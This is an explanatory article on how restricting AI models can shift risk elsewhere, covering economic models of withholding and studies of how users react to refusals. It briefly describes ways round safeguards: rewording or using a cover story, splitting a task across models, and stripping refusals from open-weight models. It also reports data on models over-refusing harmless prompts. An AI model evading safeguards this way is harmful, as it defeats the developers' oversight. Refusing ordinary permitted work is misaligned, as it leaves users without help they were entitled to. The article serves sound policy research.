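# Risk shifting when AI developers withhold or restrict capabilities

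## How restricting one AI model can move risk elsewhere

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) models often limit what people can do with them. A restriction is any limit that a developer or a government puts on a model's release, abilities, permitted uses or users. Restrictions are usually meant to prevent misuse. For example, a model that helps a security engineer find flaws in a hospital's software can also help a criminal find them.

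The restriction removes some harm if the criminal then gives up, but only moves it if the criminal gets the same help from another model. Risk shifting means that risk falls at the restricted model and rises somewhere else, whether at a rival's model, among a different set of users or inside the developer's offices.

Opinions differ on how much restrictions displace risk. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues that restricting access may displace risk rather than reduce it, unless people also get a supervised way to reach similar capabilities. Most safeguards against misuse, such as trained refusals, filters, monitoring and account checks, are based on the expectation that making misuse harder will reduce it. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, conceded in its June 2026 launch announcement for Claude Fable 5 that it probably can't prevent every universal jailbreak,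 a general-purpose trick for getting a model past its safeguards. It wants to make the remaining ones so slow and costly that it can catch people before they use them at scale. Both positions could be right, since the same extra effort might stop a bored teenager but only redirect a state hacking team.

### The smaller tank

Chemical engineers ran into this problem decades ago. In 1977 Trevor Kletz, a safety adviser at Imperial Chemical Industries, gave a lecture titled "What you don't have, can't leak". He urged plants to store smaller amounts of hazardous material, instead of storing a lot, as was usual, and relying on alarms and procedures for safety. The National Research Council's *The Use and Storage of Methyl Isocyanate (MIC) at Bayer CropScience* (2012), a review of a pesticide plant in West Virginia, describes the lecture and how its advice can backfire.

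Suppose a plant shrinks its storage tank for a toxic chemical. The smaller tank may no longer suit deliveries by railway tank car, so the supplier sends trucks instead. A rail car holds about ten times as much as a truck, so the plant needs many more deliveries. The change makes people who live beside the plant safer but exposes people along the truck route to more risk. Depending on the route, the total risk may go up.

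A spill on the road is also harder to handle than one at the plant, which has leak detectors and staff who know the few chemicals they work with. A truck can crash anywhere, and the public crew that responds may have hundreds of different chemicals passing through its district. So the National Research Council tells engineers to ask whether any such change has reduced risk or moved it somewhere else.

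Sometimes the risk has in fact fallen. Hendershot (2004), in *Inherently Safer Design*, describes a process that used ethylene oxide, which was shipped in and stored in a large tank. The solution was to build a new plant next to the ethylene oxide producer and connect the two by pipeline, which ended both the transport and the storage. A 2014 article from the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) in the United States describes a similar case. An American manufacturer had been bringing in methyl isocyanate, the gas that escaped in the Bhopal disaster, from 1,200 miles away. Within six months of Bhopal, the manufacturer was making the chemical on site and using it immediately, with never more than a few pounds in the plant.

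In both of these cases the engineers removed the need for deliveries. The smaller tank did not, and the chemical came in by another route. Like the smaller tank, most AI restrictions block a supply without reducing the demand. The comparison is imperfect, because a factory has a production schedule to meet, while a person who idly wonders how to get into a neighbour's email account may lose interest at the first refusal.

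### Forms of restriction

The bluntest option is to withhold a model from the public entirely. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both hold models far more powerful than anything they have released, and that people at both companies are debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use.

Under vetted access, only approved people or organisations can use a model. Security teams and life scientists can apply for Claude Mythos 5.2 on its product page (Anthropic, *Claude Mythos 5.2*), while everyone else uses Claude Fable 5.2. Both are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). OpenAI similarly planned to release its Astra model broadly but open its full hacking ability only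 to a limited group of testers, according to Fried (*OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*, 2026).

A developer can also give everyone access to a model but block particular requests. The model may be trained to refuse them, or a separate filter may block the answer. Anthropic has long used such filters to stop its models from answering a narrow range of questions about biological weapons.

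Routing requests to a weaker model is a milder form of restriction. When the filters on Claude Fable 5 detected a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and the user got a notice. At launch, this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Routing is unusual among restrictions because the developer supplies the substitute itself, so the user stays on a service the developer can monitor.

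Finally, a developer or government can exclude people by age or country. In 2026, Claude Mythos 5 was temporarily unavailable under US export controls. After the US government approved, Anthropic restored access for a set of US organisations, although it had already extended its partner programme to organisations in more than fifteen countries.

### What a blocked user can do next

Take someone who asks a hosted model, one that runs on its developer's servers, to write code that exploits a software flaw. The model declines. That person now has roughly seven choices:

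- Give up. The use doesn't happen, and if it was a harmful one, the restriction has prevented the harm.
- Retry, with different wording, a cover story or a new account. If this works, the safeguard has failed, but the risk hasn't gone anywhere: it is still at the restricted model.
- Wait. Rivals catch up and developers change their rules. A biologist whose question Fable 5 wouldn't handle in June 2026 might have had better luck in August, when Anthropic loosened the biology filters.
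- Switch to another company's hosted model. Its safeguards may be weaker, but there is still a company that can watch the account and close it.
- Run an open-weight model, with no company watching.
- Combine weaker tools, for instance by splitting the task into innocent-looking pieces for several models and assembling the results.
- Go back to search engines, textbooks, forums or a hired expert.

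Substitution means carrying out a blocked use by another route, and the substitution rate is the share of blocked uses that are carried out this way. The rate is hard to measure because some users wait before they try another route. Someone who counts substitutions a week after a refusal will record users who are still waiting as having given up.

Much of the argument about displacement depends on open-weight models. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and Gomes uses "open-weight" for models whose weights other people can download, run and adapt, which isn't quite the same as open-source software. Free programs such as Ollama and LM Studio run compressed versions on ordinary computers, where no provider can see the requests or cut the user off. The user can also retrain the model until it stops refusing harmful requests, which makes it an uncensored model. Gomes notes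 that this takes negligible computing power. A user who moves from a hosted service to an uncensored model is no longer supervised by any provider, as they would be on another hosted service.

Whether people give up or look for another route depends largely on who they are. Opportunistic misusers act only if misuse is easy and will often give up, while sophisticated adversaries have the resources to keep looking. Anthropic expects to face sophisticated adversaries, since it says that people who stand to profit from cyberattacks will have reason to try to get around its safeguards.

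The choice also depends on how good the alternatives are. Marginal risk is the risk a model adds beyond what people could already do by other means. The Fable 5 announcement applies this idea to help that attackers "couldn't have received from other sources", such as search engines. If a model that anyone can download for free can already do the same job, blocking the hosted model prevents very little. A restriction can therefore lose its value as open-weight models improve, even if the restriction itself stays the same.

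### Shifts in which nobody switches

Risk can also move even if no blocked user switches to another model. A developer may hold back its strongest model while it or someone else releases smaller models that have some of the same capabilities and spread widely. Distillation, which means training a smaller or rival model on the outputs of a stronger one, speeds this up. Anthropic says it has found large-scale attempts to distil Claude and warns that others could release the resulting models without proper safeguards. People who never asked for the restricted model would then have some of its capabilities.

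Small models may escape the strictest legal oversight. Gomes points out that the European Union's AI Act applies its heaviest oversight to models presumed to pose systemic risk, which are those trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Small models can fall well below that threshold. Each copy is less dangerous than the model the developer held back, but there may be a great many copies, all unsupervised.

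This counts as risk shifting only if the restriction is part of the reason small models spread. It could be, if people distil a strong model because they can't get it, or choose a small one because it doesn't refuse. But small models are also cheap, and Gomes reports steep falls in the cost of running AI. Low cost would have spread them with or without any restriction.

Risk can also move through internal use, because the developer's staff go on working with a model that is withheld from the public. Mills reports that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and that unreleased models were behind some of the industry's most shocking safety incidents, including the hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills. OpenAI also seems to treat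 internal use as a separate subject, since its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document for that model, has its own section on internal deployment.

This is the reverse of the chemical example, like making fewer deliveries by storing more of the chemical at the plant. Again, the restriction is only part of the cause, because developers use their models internally before release anyway. Withholding a model shifts risk only to the extent that it makes this internal use longer, heavier or less visible to outsiders. The incidents Mills describes show that internal models can do damage, but not how much of that damage a public release would have avoided, and a release could have added damage of its own.

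### Moved usage and moved harm

The number of users who switch to another model after a restriction is a poor measure of displaced risk, because most of them may never have been dangerous. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives, while still barring riskier work such as virology and toxicology. This doesn't prove that 85% of the blocked requests were harmless, since Anthropic may have accepted a little more risk in exchange for fewer complaints. But it does suggest that a large share of the people the filters stopped were doing ordinary biology. If all of those people had switched to a rival model, they would have brought hardly any risk with them.

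Even a malicious user may do less damage after switching. The substitute may be a worse model, or the user may lack the skill to set it up and notice its errors. Gomes's evidence for displacement includes smuggled chips and employees who use prohibited chatbots at work. Both are good evidence that people get around restrictions, but neither measures how much harm those people went on to do.

The opposite error is also possible. If the few people who switch are the determined ones, a tiny shift in usage could account for most of the harm. They may also end up with a tool that never refuses and keeps no records for investigators. Even without misuse, a restriction can cause harm by leaving a security team without the tool it needs to find a flaw before an attacker does.

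### What different kinds of evidence can show

In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. Those who act early may lock in measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. Restrictions raise this dilemma because knowing what one achieved would require comparing what happened with what would have happened without it, which nobody can observe. Each available kind of evidence provides part of that comparison.

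| Kind of evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Economic models | Under which assumptions withholding slows attackers more than defenders | Whether those assumptions hold |
| Preference data and experiments on refusals | How people react when a model turns them down | Whether determined misusers react the same way |
| Usage records, such as those from the weeks when Claude Fable 5 was suspended | Where the traffic went | What people did when they got there |
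| Counts of uncensored models | How large the supply of unsupervised substitutes is | How many downloads led to any harm |
| Case reports | That a shift happened at least once, and by what steps | How often it happens |
| Release records | How long developers kept a model to themselves and their partners | What went on inside during that time |
| Tests of small models and of several weaker models combined | What a substitute is able to do | Whether anyone uses it that way |
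| Audits of chatbot answers on drugs and self-harm | What a person gets in place of the blocked answer | What that person does next |
| Population studies and natural experiments from other fields | Whether total harm fell or only changed its form | Whether AI misuse follows the same pattern |

Population studies come closest to measuring harm directly. Researchers in suicide prevention, for example, can check whether deaths by other methods rose after one method became harder to access. There is little comparable evidence for AI. Even for scams, fraud and blackmail, where many individual cases have been documented, Bengio and colleagues found limited systematic data on how common and how severe the harm is.

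## Economic models of whom withholding delays

Developers often defend restrictions as a way to gain time. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) asks whom they delay. If a state hacking agency can steal a comparable model while a hospital's small IT team waits for approval, the restriction slows the hospital more than the agency. Commey models this mathematically, with attackers and defenders finding substitutes at different speeds. Commey admits that the results are elementary, but they show which number each argument about delay depends on.

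### Three groups and four policies

The model has three groups: sophisticated adversaries, opportunistic misusers and defenders. The number of opportunistic misusers grows as access gets easier. Defenders are the scattered maintainers, companies and public bodies that could use the AI model to protect themselves and others.

The developer chooses among four policies:

- Controlled access: people use the model through a hosted or gated service, which the developer can monitor and withdraw.
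- A defender-first window: selected defenders get the model now, and everyone gets the weights on a set date.
- Safeguarded open weights: anyone can download the model at once, with built-in safeguards that a skilled user can strip out.
- Minimally restricted open weights: anyone can download it, with few safeguards to strip.

The first policy covers both a filtered chatbot with millions of customers and a model reserved for a few vetted partners, though these surely differ in how many defenders they leave waiting. None of the four policies withholds the model from everyone outside the company.

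Under controlled access, adversaries and defenders can each develop their own model, steal the weights, distil the hosted version, buy access through a middleman or use a rival's release. Commey assumes that each group finds an adequate substitute at a constant rate, so a group that has searched for two years without success is no more likely to succeed next month than one that has just started. Each group's overall rate is the sum of the rates for its separate routes. The paper's baseline rates are 0.95 a year for adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, so the average waits are about 1.05 and 1.43 years.

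### Access time under restriction

The first result compares how long each group has the capability while the restriction lasts. Commey discounts the future at 0.35 a year, so access next year counts for less than access today. The discount can be treated as a random cutoff, arriving at a constant rate of 0.35 a year, after which access no longer counts. A group's access then counts only if it finds a substitute before the cutoff.

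When two events each have a constant rate, the chance that one comes first is its rate divided by the sum of both rates. This chance is 0.95/(0.95 + 0.35), or 73%, for adversaries and 0.70/(0.70 + 0.35), or 67%, for defenders. Each percentage is also the share of full, discounted access time that the group keeps under the restriction.

A group's share always rises with its own rate of substitution, so restriction leaves adversaries with more access time than defenders if and only if adversaries find substitutes faster. At the baseline, the adversaries' advantage is worth about two months of present access on average, but by the same rule defenders would still find a substitute first in about 42% of cases.

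The restriction has reduced adversaries' access time by 27%, which could be well worth doing, but it has also reduced defenders' by 33%.

### What a release adds after one year

A policymaker may care more about who has the capability by a particular date. If a group obtains a substitute at a constant rate, the chance that it still has none after some number of years is e^(−rate × years). A public release gives everyone the model at once, so by that date it has added capability only for those who would otherwise still be without it.

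After one year at the baseline rates, release adds about 39% of the capability (e^−0.95) for sophisticated adversaries and about 50% (e^−0.70) for defenders, assuming the model is equally useful to both. Opportunistic misusers have almost no substitute, so their rate is close to zero and they gain nearly all of the capability.

Whether release comes out ahead depends heavily on the gain to opportunistic misusers. If a unit of capability prevents as much harm when a defender has it as it causes when a sophisticated adversary has it, release leads by 11 percentage points. Opportunistic misusers would cancel this lead if, as a group, they did just 11% as much harm per unit of capability as the sophisticated adversaries, even without counting the drawback of being unable to recall the weights.

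Release can also benefit adversaries more than defenders. Commey gives an example in which defenders substitute quickly (1.5 a year) and adversaries slowly (0.2), so release adds 82% to the adversaries and 22% to the defenders. In another, adversaries substitute four times as fast as defenders but still gain slightly more from release because they find the model five times as useful.

### When release overtakes control

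Commey compares public release with control by adding up the harms and benefits of access. In the simplest version, harm rises in proportion to adversaries' access and falls in proportion to defenders'. Under public release, adversaries have the model from the first day, so how fast they can find substitutes makes no difference. Under control, the faster they find substitutes, the less harm the restriction prevents. Control's advantage over release can therefore only shrink as adversaries get faster, and there is at most one speed at which the better choice switches from control to release.

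The threshold depends on how large that lead is when adversaries have no substitute. Let L be that lead as a share of all the discounted harm that adversaries could do with the model. Release overtakes control when adversaries find a substitute at a rate above 0.35 × L/(1 − L) a year. If L is 50%, the threshold is 0.35 a year, an average wait of nearly three years. If L is 75%, it is 1.05 a year, an average wait of about eleven months, and the rate for Commey's baseline adversaries is just below it. If L is 90%, adversaries would need to find a substitute within about four months on average for release to overtake control.

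There may be no threshold. If opportunistic misuse is severe enough, or permanently losing control over the weights is harmful enough, control is better however quickly adversaries find a substitute. If open access has large enough benefits of other kinds, release is better even if adversaries never find one. The threshold is lower when many independent defenders make each other more effective, as long as release reaches more of them than control does.

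Commey also considers a state that already has an adequate substitute for the model. Restricting the model then doesn't reduce that state's capability, and may leave defenders without a tool. The restriction can still be justified by the misuse it prevents among other actors. This reasoning assesses marginal risk separately for each actor.

### A head start for selected defenders

The defender-first window gives selected defenders the model before anyone else, but this access protects nobody until they have used it, for example to find a flaw, fix it and install the fix. Commey counts the window as a success only if the selected defenders finish before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release.

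This is another race. The chance that defenders finish before adversaries find a substitute is the deployment rate divided by the sum of the two rates. Multiply it by the chance that at least one of these events happens before the window closes:

deployment rate/(deployment rate + adversary rate) × (1 − e^(−(deployment rate + adversary rate) × window length))

In the paper's example, defenders deploy at a rate of 0.5 a year, adversaries substitute at 4 a year and the window lasts one year. The defenders' chance of success is 11.0%, and keeping the window open forever would raise it only to 11.1%. If adversaries instead substitute at the baseline rate of 0.95 a year, the chance is 26.4%, so slow defenders would usually fail even against fairly slow adversaries. Commey's baseline defenders deploy at 2.5 a year and would succeed about 70% of the time against the same adversaries.

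Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) view such windows more favourably in *The Oracle's Gambit*. In their game, a developer decides when to release a model, and then an attacker and a defender race to exploit or patch the same software flaws. The defender needs more time because a patch must be built, tested, shipped and installed, while the attacker only needs a working exploit. If both sides get better models at the same time, attacks become more frequent and the defender is hardly better off. Giving the defender the new model first was the best policy in 80–95% of random draws for each of four model upgrades.

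For the step from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected partners first, the calculated best window was about 168 days. Landolt and colleagues warn that the conversion into days is approximate. It uses success rates that GPT-5.1, playing five security experts, estimated from benchmark results.

The two papers differ mainly in their assumptions about substitutes. In the game, the attacker must use the previous generation until the developer releases the new one, whereas in Commey's model adversaries can get an equivalent elsewhere at any time. Under Commey's formula, a 168-day window succeeds about 58% of the time with the baseline rates, but only about 17% of the time with the slow defenders. The window may still be the best option available, but its length is a poor guide to how much protection it gives.

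Both models borrow from research on software flaws. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) examines how long a public body should give a software vendor to patch a flaw before disclosing it. The deadline both holds off attackers and affects how quickly the vendor works. The best deadline leaves the vendor enough time to write the patch but keeps up the pressure. Commey's formula, by contrast, uses a fixed deployment rate, so a longer window always improves defenders' chance of a head start, but real defenders given two years might start later. Commey advises developers to tie the window to milestones such as tested patches, which would help.

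The value of a delay also depends on whether a patch exists. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argue that AI researchers borrowed too readily from computer security, where a fix often takes weeks to write and spreads by automatic update. They describe criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive over the telephone. The attack worked because people recognise each other by voice, which no software update can change. For misuse of this kind, the deployment rate may be close to zero, in which case no delay would be long enough.

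### Safeguards that users can remove

Commey assumes that sophisticated adversaries can remove the safeguards from open weights whenever they like. The safeguards can still be worth having, because opportunistic misusers may not know how to remove them or may not bother to. This benefit has to be weighed against the inconvenience to defenders, whose legitimate requests are also refused.

In the baseline, opportunistic misuse would reduce welfare by 0.62 units a year without safeguards. Safeguards deter 62% of this misuse, which prevents a loss of about 0.38 units. They also reduce the defenders' contribution by 13%, a loss of about 0.20 units if each unit of defensive capability removes one unit of harm. Counting only these two effects, opportunistic misuse would have to fall by about half before the safeguards stopped producing a net benefit.

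The weak point is the assumed 62% deterrence. Commey tests other values, from 10% to 95% in the widest scan, but keeps deterrence constant over time in each run. Once one skilled person removes the safeguards and posts the uncensored model publicly, an opportunistic misuser only has to find and download it. How much deterrence remains then depends on how easy such copies are to find and run.

### How the ranking changes with the inputs

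The full version of the model compares all four policies, and in it large gaps between attack and defence do disproportionate harm. Commey ran it at the baseline values and then at 2,048 other combinations of thirteen inputs. Two further scans used narrower and wider ranges for the same inputs.

| Policy | Welfare at baseline (higher is better) | Main scan: share of combinations where it is best | Widest scan: same share |
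|---|---|---|---|
| Defender-first window | −1.067 | 31% | 24% |
| Safeguarded open weights | −1.112 | 44% | 33% |
| Controlled access | −1.459 | 18% | 32% |
| Minimally restricted open weights | −1.955 | 7% | 11% |

These shares count points within ranges that Commey picked, so they aren't probabilities, and they change with the ranges. Controlled access is best at 8% of points in the narrowest scan and 32% in the widest. The best window at the baseline lasts 1.72 years, close to the two-year maximum that Commey allowed, so Commey doesn't recommend that length.

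Controlled access's share of wins falls from 25% to 13% between the slowest and fastest quarters of the range for adversary substitution relative to defenders. Its share rises from 2.5% to 38% between the lowest and highest quarters of the range for opportunistic misuse. The case for control therefore depends more on the amount of opportunistic misuse than on how fast sophisticated adversaries get around restrictions, even though the paper is about those adversaries.

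The benefits of openness matter about as much. Commey assumes that open weights bring gains such as privacy, competition and local control. At baseline, these are worth 0.34 units a year for safeguarded open weights and 0.08 for controlled access. As the scan scales up that premium, controlled access's share of wins falls from 31.5% to 6.5%. Commey calls the ordering of these benefits the model's most consequential structural assumption. If open weights bring smaller gains than Commey assumes, controlled access should do better than the table suggests.

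### Where the assumptions strain

The assumption that each group finds its substitute independently seems doubtful for open-weight models, because adversaries and defenders can download a rival's model on the day its weights are published. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2, then the strongest open-weight model for hacking tasks, and found it about level with closed models released four to seven months earlier (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, 2026). In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI reported a gap of six to seven months in cyber capabilities, with the newer GLM-5.3 as the leading open-weight model (*Open-weight models*). It also found an average lag of four months in general capability since January 2026.

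If a newly restricted model followed this pattern, everyone able to run the open equivalent would have a substitute after about half a year. In Commey's baseline, adversaries have only a 38% chance of having a substitute by then, and defenders 30%. After a year, an immediate release would have added almost nothing to any group's capabilities, including those of the opportunistic misusers who gain nearly everything in the worked example. Most of the protection and most of the drawbacks of restriction would come in the first six months.

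AISI says its result doesn't predict whether open models will match the more recent jumps in capability by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Commey also points out that the gap between release dates doesn't measure how long a given actor needs to obtain and use a substitute. The developer of Kimi K3, an open-weight model released in July 2026, recommends running it on at least 64 specialised processors. A state agency can get these more easily than a small hospital, so a model released to everyone on the same day may still favour the better-funded side.

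AISI treats the gap as preparation time for defenders who have access to the strongest closed models, and it does give them that time. Commey worries about defenders who lack that access.

The model also treats access as all or nothing, but real substitutes are often partial. In AISI's simulated 32-step attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled. Someone who needs only the early steps therefore has a substitute today, but someone who needs the whole attack doesn't. A single rate can't describe both cases, so the model would need a separate rate for each task.

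Commey chose the baseline values to illustrate the mechanism, and nobody has measured them for even one task. The difference between 0.95 and 0.70, which decides who gains access time, is therefore an assumption. Commey also lists six unmeasured quantities that a real decision would need, including how long each group takes to find a substitute, how much harm newly enabled attackers would do and how often hosted models block legitimate defensive work. A developer can use the theorem to decide what to measure, but it can't show that adversaries find substitutes faster.

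Shevlane and Dafoe argued earlier that the danger of publishing research depends on whether attackers would have got the knowledge anyway and whether they can absorb and apply it. The people who gain most are in a "Goldilocks zone", capable enough to use the research but not to discover it themselves. This qualifies Commey's claim about opportunistic misusers, who gain nearly everything only if they can operate the model once they have it. That is plausible for a chatbot, but less so for weights that need a rack of processors to run.

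Commey counts rivals' releases as one way adversaries can obtain a substitute. Shevlane and Dafoe accept that attackers may make a discovery on their own, but they would leave out the argument that another research group will soon publish the same thing. They think researchers should instead ask which decision they would want the whole field to adopt. Leaving out rivals' releases would lower the rate at which adversaries obtain substitutes, probably by a lot, and strengthen the case for control.

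Whether to take other developers' releases as given depends on who is deciding. A single developer can't stop its rivals from publishing weights and would be mistaken to ignore those releases. A government, or a group of developers that could agree on a common rule, has some influence over them. If each developer takes the others' releases as given, all of them may conclude that restraint is pointless, and each new release makes that conclusion look more reasonable to the next developer.

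## Preference data and experiments on how users respond to refusals

Commey's results depend on how quickly people find substitutes for a restricted model, which nobody has measured. Researchers do have data on how people react when a model refuses a request, which comes before any search for a substitute. People who resent a refusal have more reason to look for another model than people who don't mind it.

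### Votes between two answers

Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors type a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one or declare a tie. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed 49,938 of these comparisons to see how visitors voted when a model refused.

Pasch first separated refusals by their stated reason. An ethical refusal rejects a request as unsafe, illegal or inappropriate, while a technical refusal cites something the model can't do, such as looking up today's gold price. A response that raises either kind of concern but still attempts the task counts as a disclaimer. Pasch labelled 3,500 responses by hand, trained a classifier on them, and used it to label the full dataset. The classifier agreed with the hand labels in 88% of test cases.

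| Type of response | Wins | Losses | Ties | Wins against an ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 36% | 33% | 31% | – |
| Answer with ethical disclaimer | 38% | 34% | 28% | 27% |
| Answer with technical disclaimer | 30% | 39% | 31% | 25% |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 46% | 39% | 13% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 51% | 41% | 4% |

Visitors preferred an ethical refusal to an ordinary answer only 4% of the time. After adjusting for which models were competing and for the length and relevance of their responses, Pasch estimates that an ethical refusal lowers a response's chance of winning by about 37 percentage points, and a technical refusal by 21. Users apparently mind ethical refusals more than refusals where the model is unable to help.

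About 70% of the ethical refusals were to prompts that OpenAI's automated moderation tool didn't flag as harmful. Many of these prompts were jokes or questions about cheating in video games. Refusals won 7% of the time on unflagged prompts and 11% on flagged ones. Their win rate was highest on prompts flagged for hate or illegal activity, at 15–17%, but only 5% on those flagged for sexual or violent content.

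Pasch concludes that users accept a refusal more readily when the request is clearly inappropriate. That is plausible, but the conclusion rests on raw win rates, which don't account for how the other model responded. On prompts about illegal activity, 51% of the votes were ties, as we would expect if both models often refused. Users may have seemed tolerant partly because they had no better answer to vote for.

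Among ethical refusals, an increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with a 9 percentage point higher win rate, and the same increase in similarity to the user's prompt with a 1.6 point higher rate. People may have preferred longer refusals because they often contain reasons or alternatives, but Pasch measured only their length.

Pasch left out conversations with more than one turn, partly because users in them might have been clarifying their request or attempting a jailbreak. This makes each vote easier to interpret, but it also removes the conversations most likely to show what people do after a refusal.

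### Competition for risky prompts

If refusals lead users to vote against a model, a strict model may lose users to a more permissive one. Kireyev and Vitorino (2025) study this in *User preferences for large language model refusals* by fitting a discrete choice model to data from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena).

A discrete choice model uses people's choices to estimate how much they value each feature of the options. Each option gets a score based on its features, such as answer quality, plus a random term for influences the researcher can't observe. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) uses a common version to estimate what privacy is worth to users. In that version, the chance that someone picks an option is e^score for that option, divided by the sum of e^score for all the options. The researcher finds the feature weights that best fit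 the observed choices, and can then change one feature, such as how often a model refuses, and recalculate what people would choose.

Kireyev and Vitorino model whether users write safe or risky prompts and which of two AI models they think responds better, given that either may refuse. Proprietary models give better responses and have larger market shares than open-source models, but they also refuse more. Their strictness makes the market less concentrated, because weaker open-source models can compete for risky prompts. Requiring every model to follow the same moderation policy could therefore increase concentration in favour of proprietary models.

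An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a strong model's answers score 2, a weak model's answers score 1 and any refusal scores −1. When both models answer, people choose the strong one 73% of the time. When only the weak one answers, the strong one's share drops to 12%. Now suppose that one prompt in ten is risky:

- If only the strong model refuses risky prompts, it wins 67% of all choices.
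- If both refuse them, it wins 71%, because people have no reason to prefer one refusal to the other.
- If both answer them, it wins 73%.

A uniform policy raises the strong model's share whether the policy is strict or permissive, so concentration is a poor guide to risk.

The more important finding for risk shifting is that weaker models can compete for risky prompts at all, which suggests that some users will accept a worse answer rather than a refusal from a better model. It is unclear how many would. The London School of Economics repository has only the paper's abstract, which gives no figures for the size of the effect. The abstract also doesn't define a risky prompt, and a prompt can be risky by a moderator's standards without leading to any harm.

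Visitors also vote without knowing which models they are comparing, so they can't seek out a permissive one, as a blocked user might.

A strict uniform policy would close this route only if the open models also followed it, and it would do little to restrict uncensored copies.

### Partial answers and flat refusals

A developer might keep more users by changing how its model refuses requests. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Let Them Down Easy!* with 480 American participants, who rated 3,840 pairs of queries and responses.

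Each query sounded neutral, but participants were given a harmless or a harmful motive for asking it. For example, when the question was how to prevent network intrusions, the participant played either an IT specialist protecting an employer or a hacker trying to get past the defences. The participant then saw one of five kinds of response: a flat refusal, a refusal with reasons, an offer of safer information, partial compliance or a full answer. Partial compliance means a vague, general answer with no indication that anything is missing.

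Participants liked full answers best, even when their motive was harmful. Partial compliance came second, lowering positive ratings from the level of full answers less than half as much as flat refusals did. Flat refusals especially reduced participants' willingness to use the model again. This is the study's closest measure of whether users would leave, but it is only a stated intention, and participants had no rival service to switch to.

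The assigned motive made little difference overall, but participants with a harmful motive reacted more negatively to refusals than those with a harmless one. This gap was largest for partial compliance, though participants with a harmful motive still preferred it to the other kinds of refusal. If real misusers react this way, partial compliance would do more to retain harmless users than harmful ones. A misuser who doesn't notice the missing details might waste some time on the vague answer, but a more careful one would notice and try another model.

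This is speculative, because Zheng and colleagues couldn't check whether participants stayed in role. Someone who plays a hacker for a few minutes also has nothing to gain from the answer, so they have no reason to look for it elsewhere.

The nine AI models that Zheng and colleagues tested used partial compliance less often than other kinds of refusal. Reward models, which developers use to grade answers during training, often ranked partial compliance last. OpenAI has since adopted a related approach, safe completions, in which the model gives as much help as it safely can.

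### What people do next

Few studies track what people do after a refusal. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), participants saw pre-generated responses, so they couldn't reword a question and try again. The paper leaves the effect of refusals on later behaviour to future research.

In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked people what happened after a chatbot refused them. They surveyed 32 people who used chatbots for mental health support, 13 of whom had met a refusal, and interviewed six users in depth. One had been using ChatGPT for spiritual guidance and switched to Gemini after ChatGPT refused. The user said Gemini couldn't go as deep, but "at least it could guide me somehow". Another was angry at first but later decided that ChatGPT had been right to recommend professional help. A third understood why the model had refused but still felt that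 nobody could help.

These interviews document a case of substitution by someone with no apparent wish to harm anyone, but they are far too few to estimate a substitution rate.

Larger surveys cover switching in general. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) surveyed 388 people, recruited mostly through technology forums. Of the 170 who gave complete answers about their usage, 82% used at least two AI models. Censorship, including excessive refusals, was the second most common frustration, after made-up facts, and appeared in 15% of comments. Users of Grok, xAI's chatbot, rated its content policy as their most important reason for choosing it, although only 26 answered. Refusals are therefore a plausible reason to switch, but the survey didn't record whether anyone had switched because of a particular refusal.

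Relying on several assistants is less common among more typical users. In Zou's survey of 1,999 Americans, weighted to match the country's AI users, four in five had tried a second assistant, but only about 43% used different main assistants for different tasks. Similarly, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) found in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* that a growing share of firms use more than one model, but most still concentrate their use on a single one.

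### The gap between preference and substitution

An arena visitor who dislikes a refusal already has another answer on the screen. Elsewhere, a user who is refused has to still want the answer, think of another service that might give it, go there and get something usable, and people can drop out at every step.

If half of refused users still want the answer, half of those try another service, and half of those succeed, the substitution rate is 12.5%. If the share is 90% at each step, the rate is 73%. Pasch's finding that people almost never prefer an ethical refusal to an ordinary answer is compatible with both rates.

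Zou found that users who worry about privacy often don't act on it. More than 80% of users were concerned about how companies use their conversations, but only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy protection. Zou attributes much of the wider gap between concern and action to a lack of knowledge, since roughly 60% didn't know whether their assistant trained on their conversations. Refused users may face a similar obstacle if they don't know which other models would answer.

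However, people can substitute without leaving a service. A ChatGPT subscriber can take one refused request to Grok and go back to ChatGPT for everything else. Most surveys would still count this person as a ChatGPT user, even though the blocked use happened anyway. Awan and colleagues point out that trying a rival can be as easy as opening another browser tab. Substitution could therefore be more common than suggested by the 43% who divide their tasks between assistants, and the four in five who have tried a second assistant already know of an alternative.

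An experiment could measure the rate more directly. A service could randomly give some users a flat refusal and others a partial answer to the same kinds of borderline request. With the users' consent, researchers would then record whether each user reworded the request, gave up or got an answer from another service. Traffic data can show people moving between services, but usually not which requests they repeat there.

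### Arena visitors and people who intend harm

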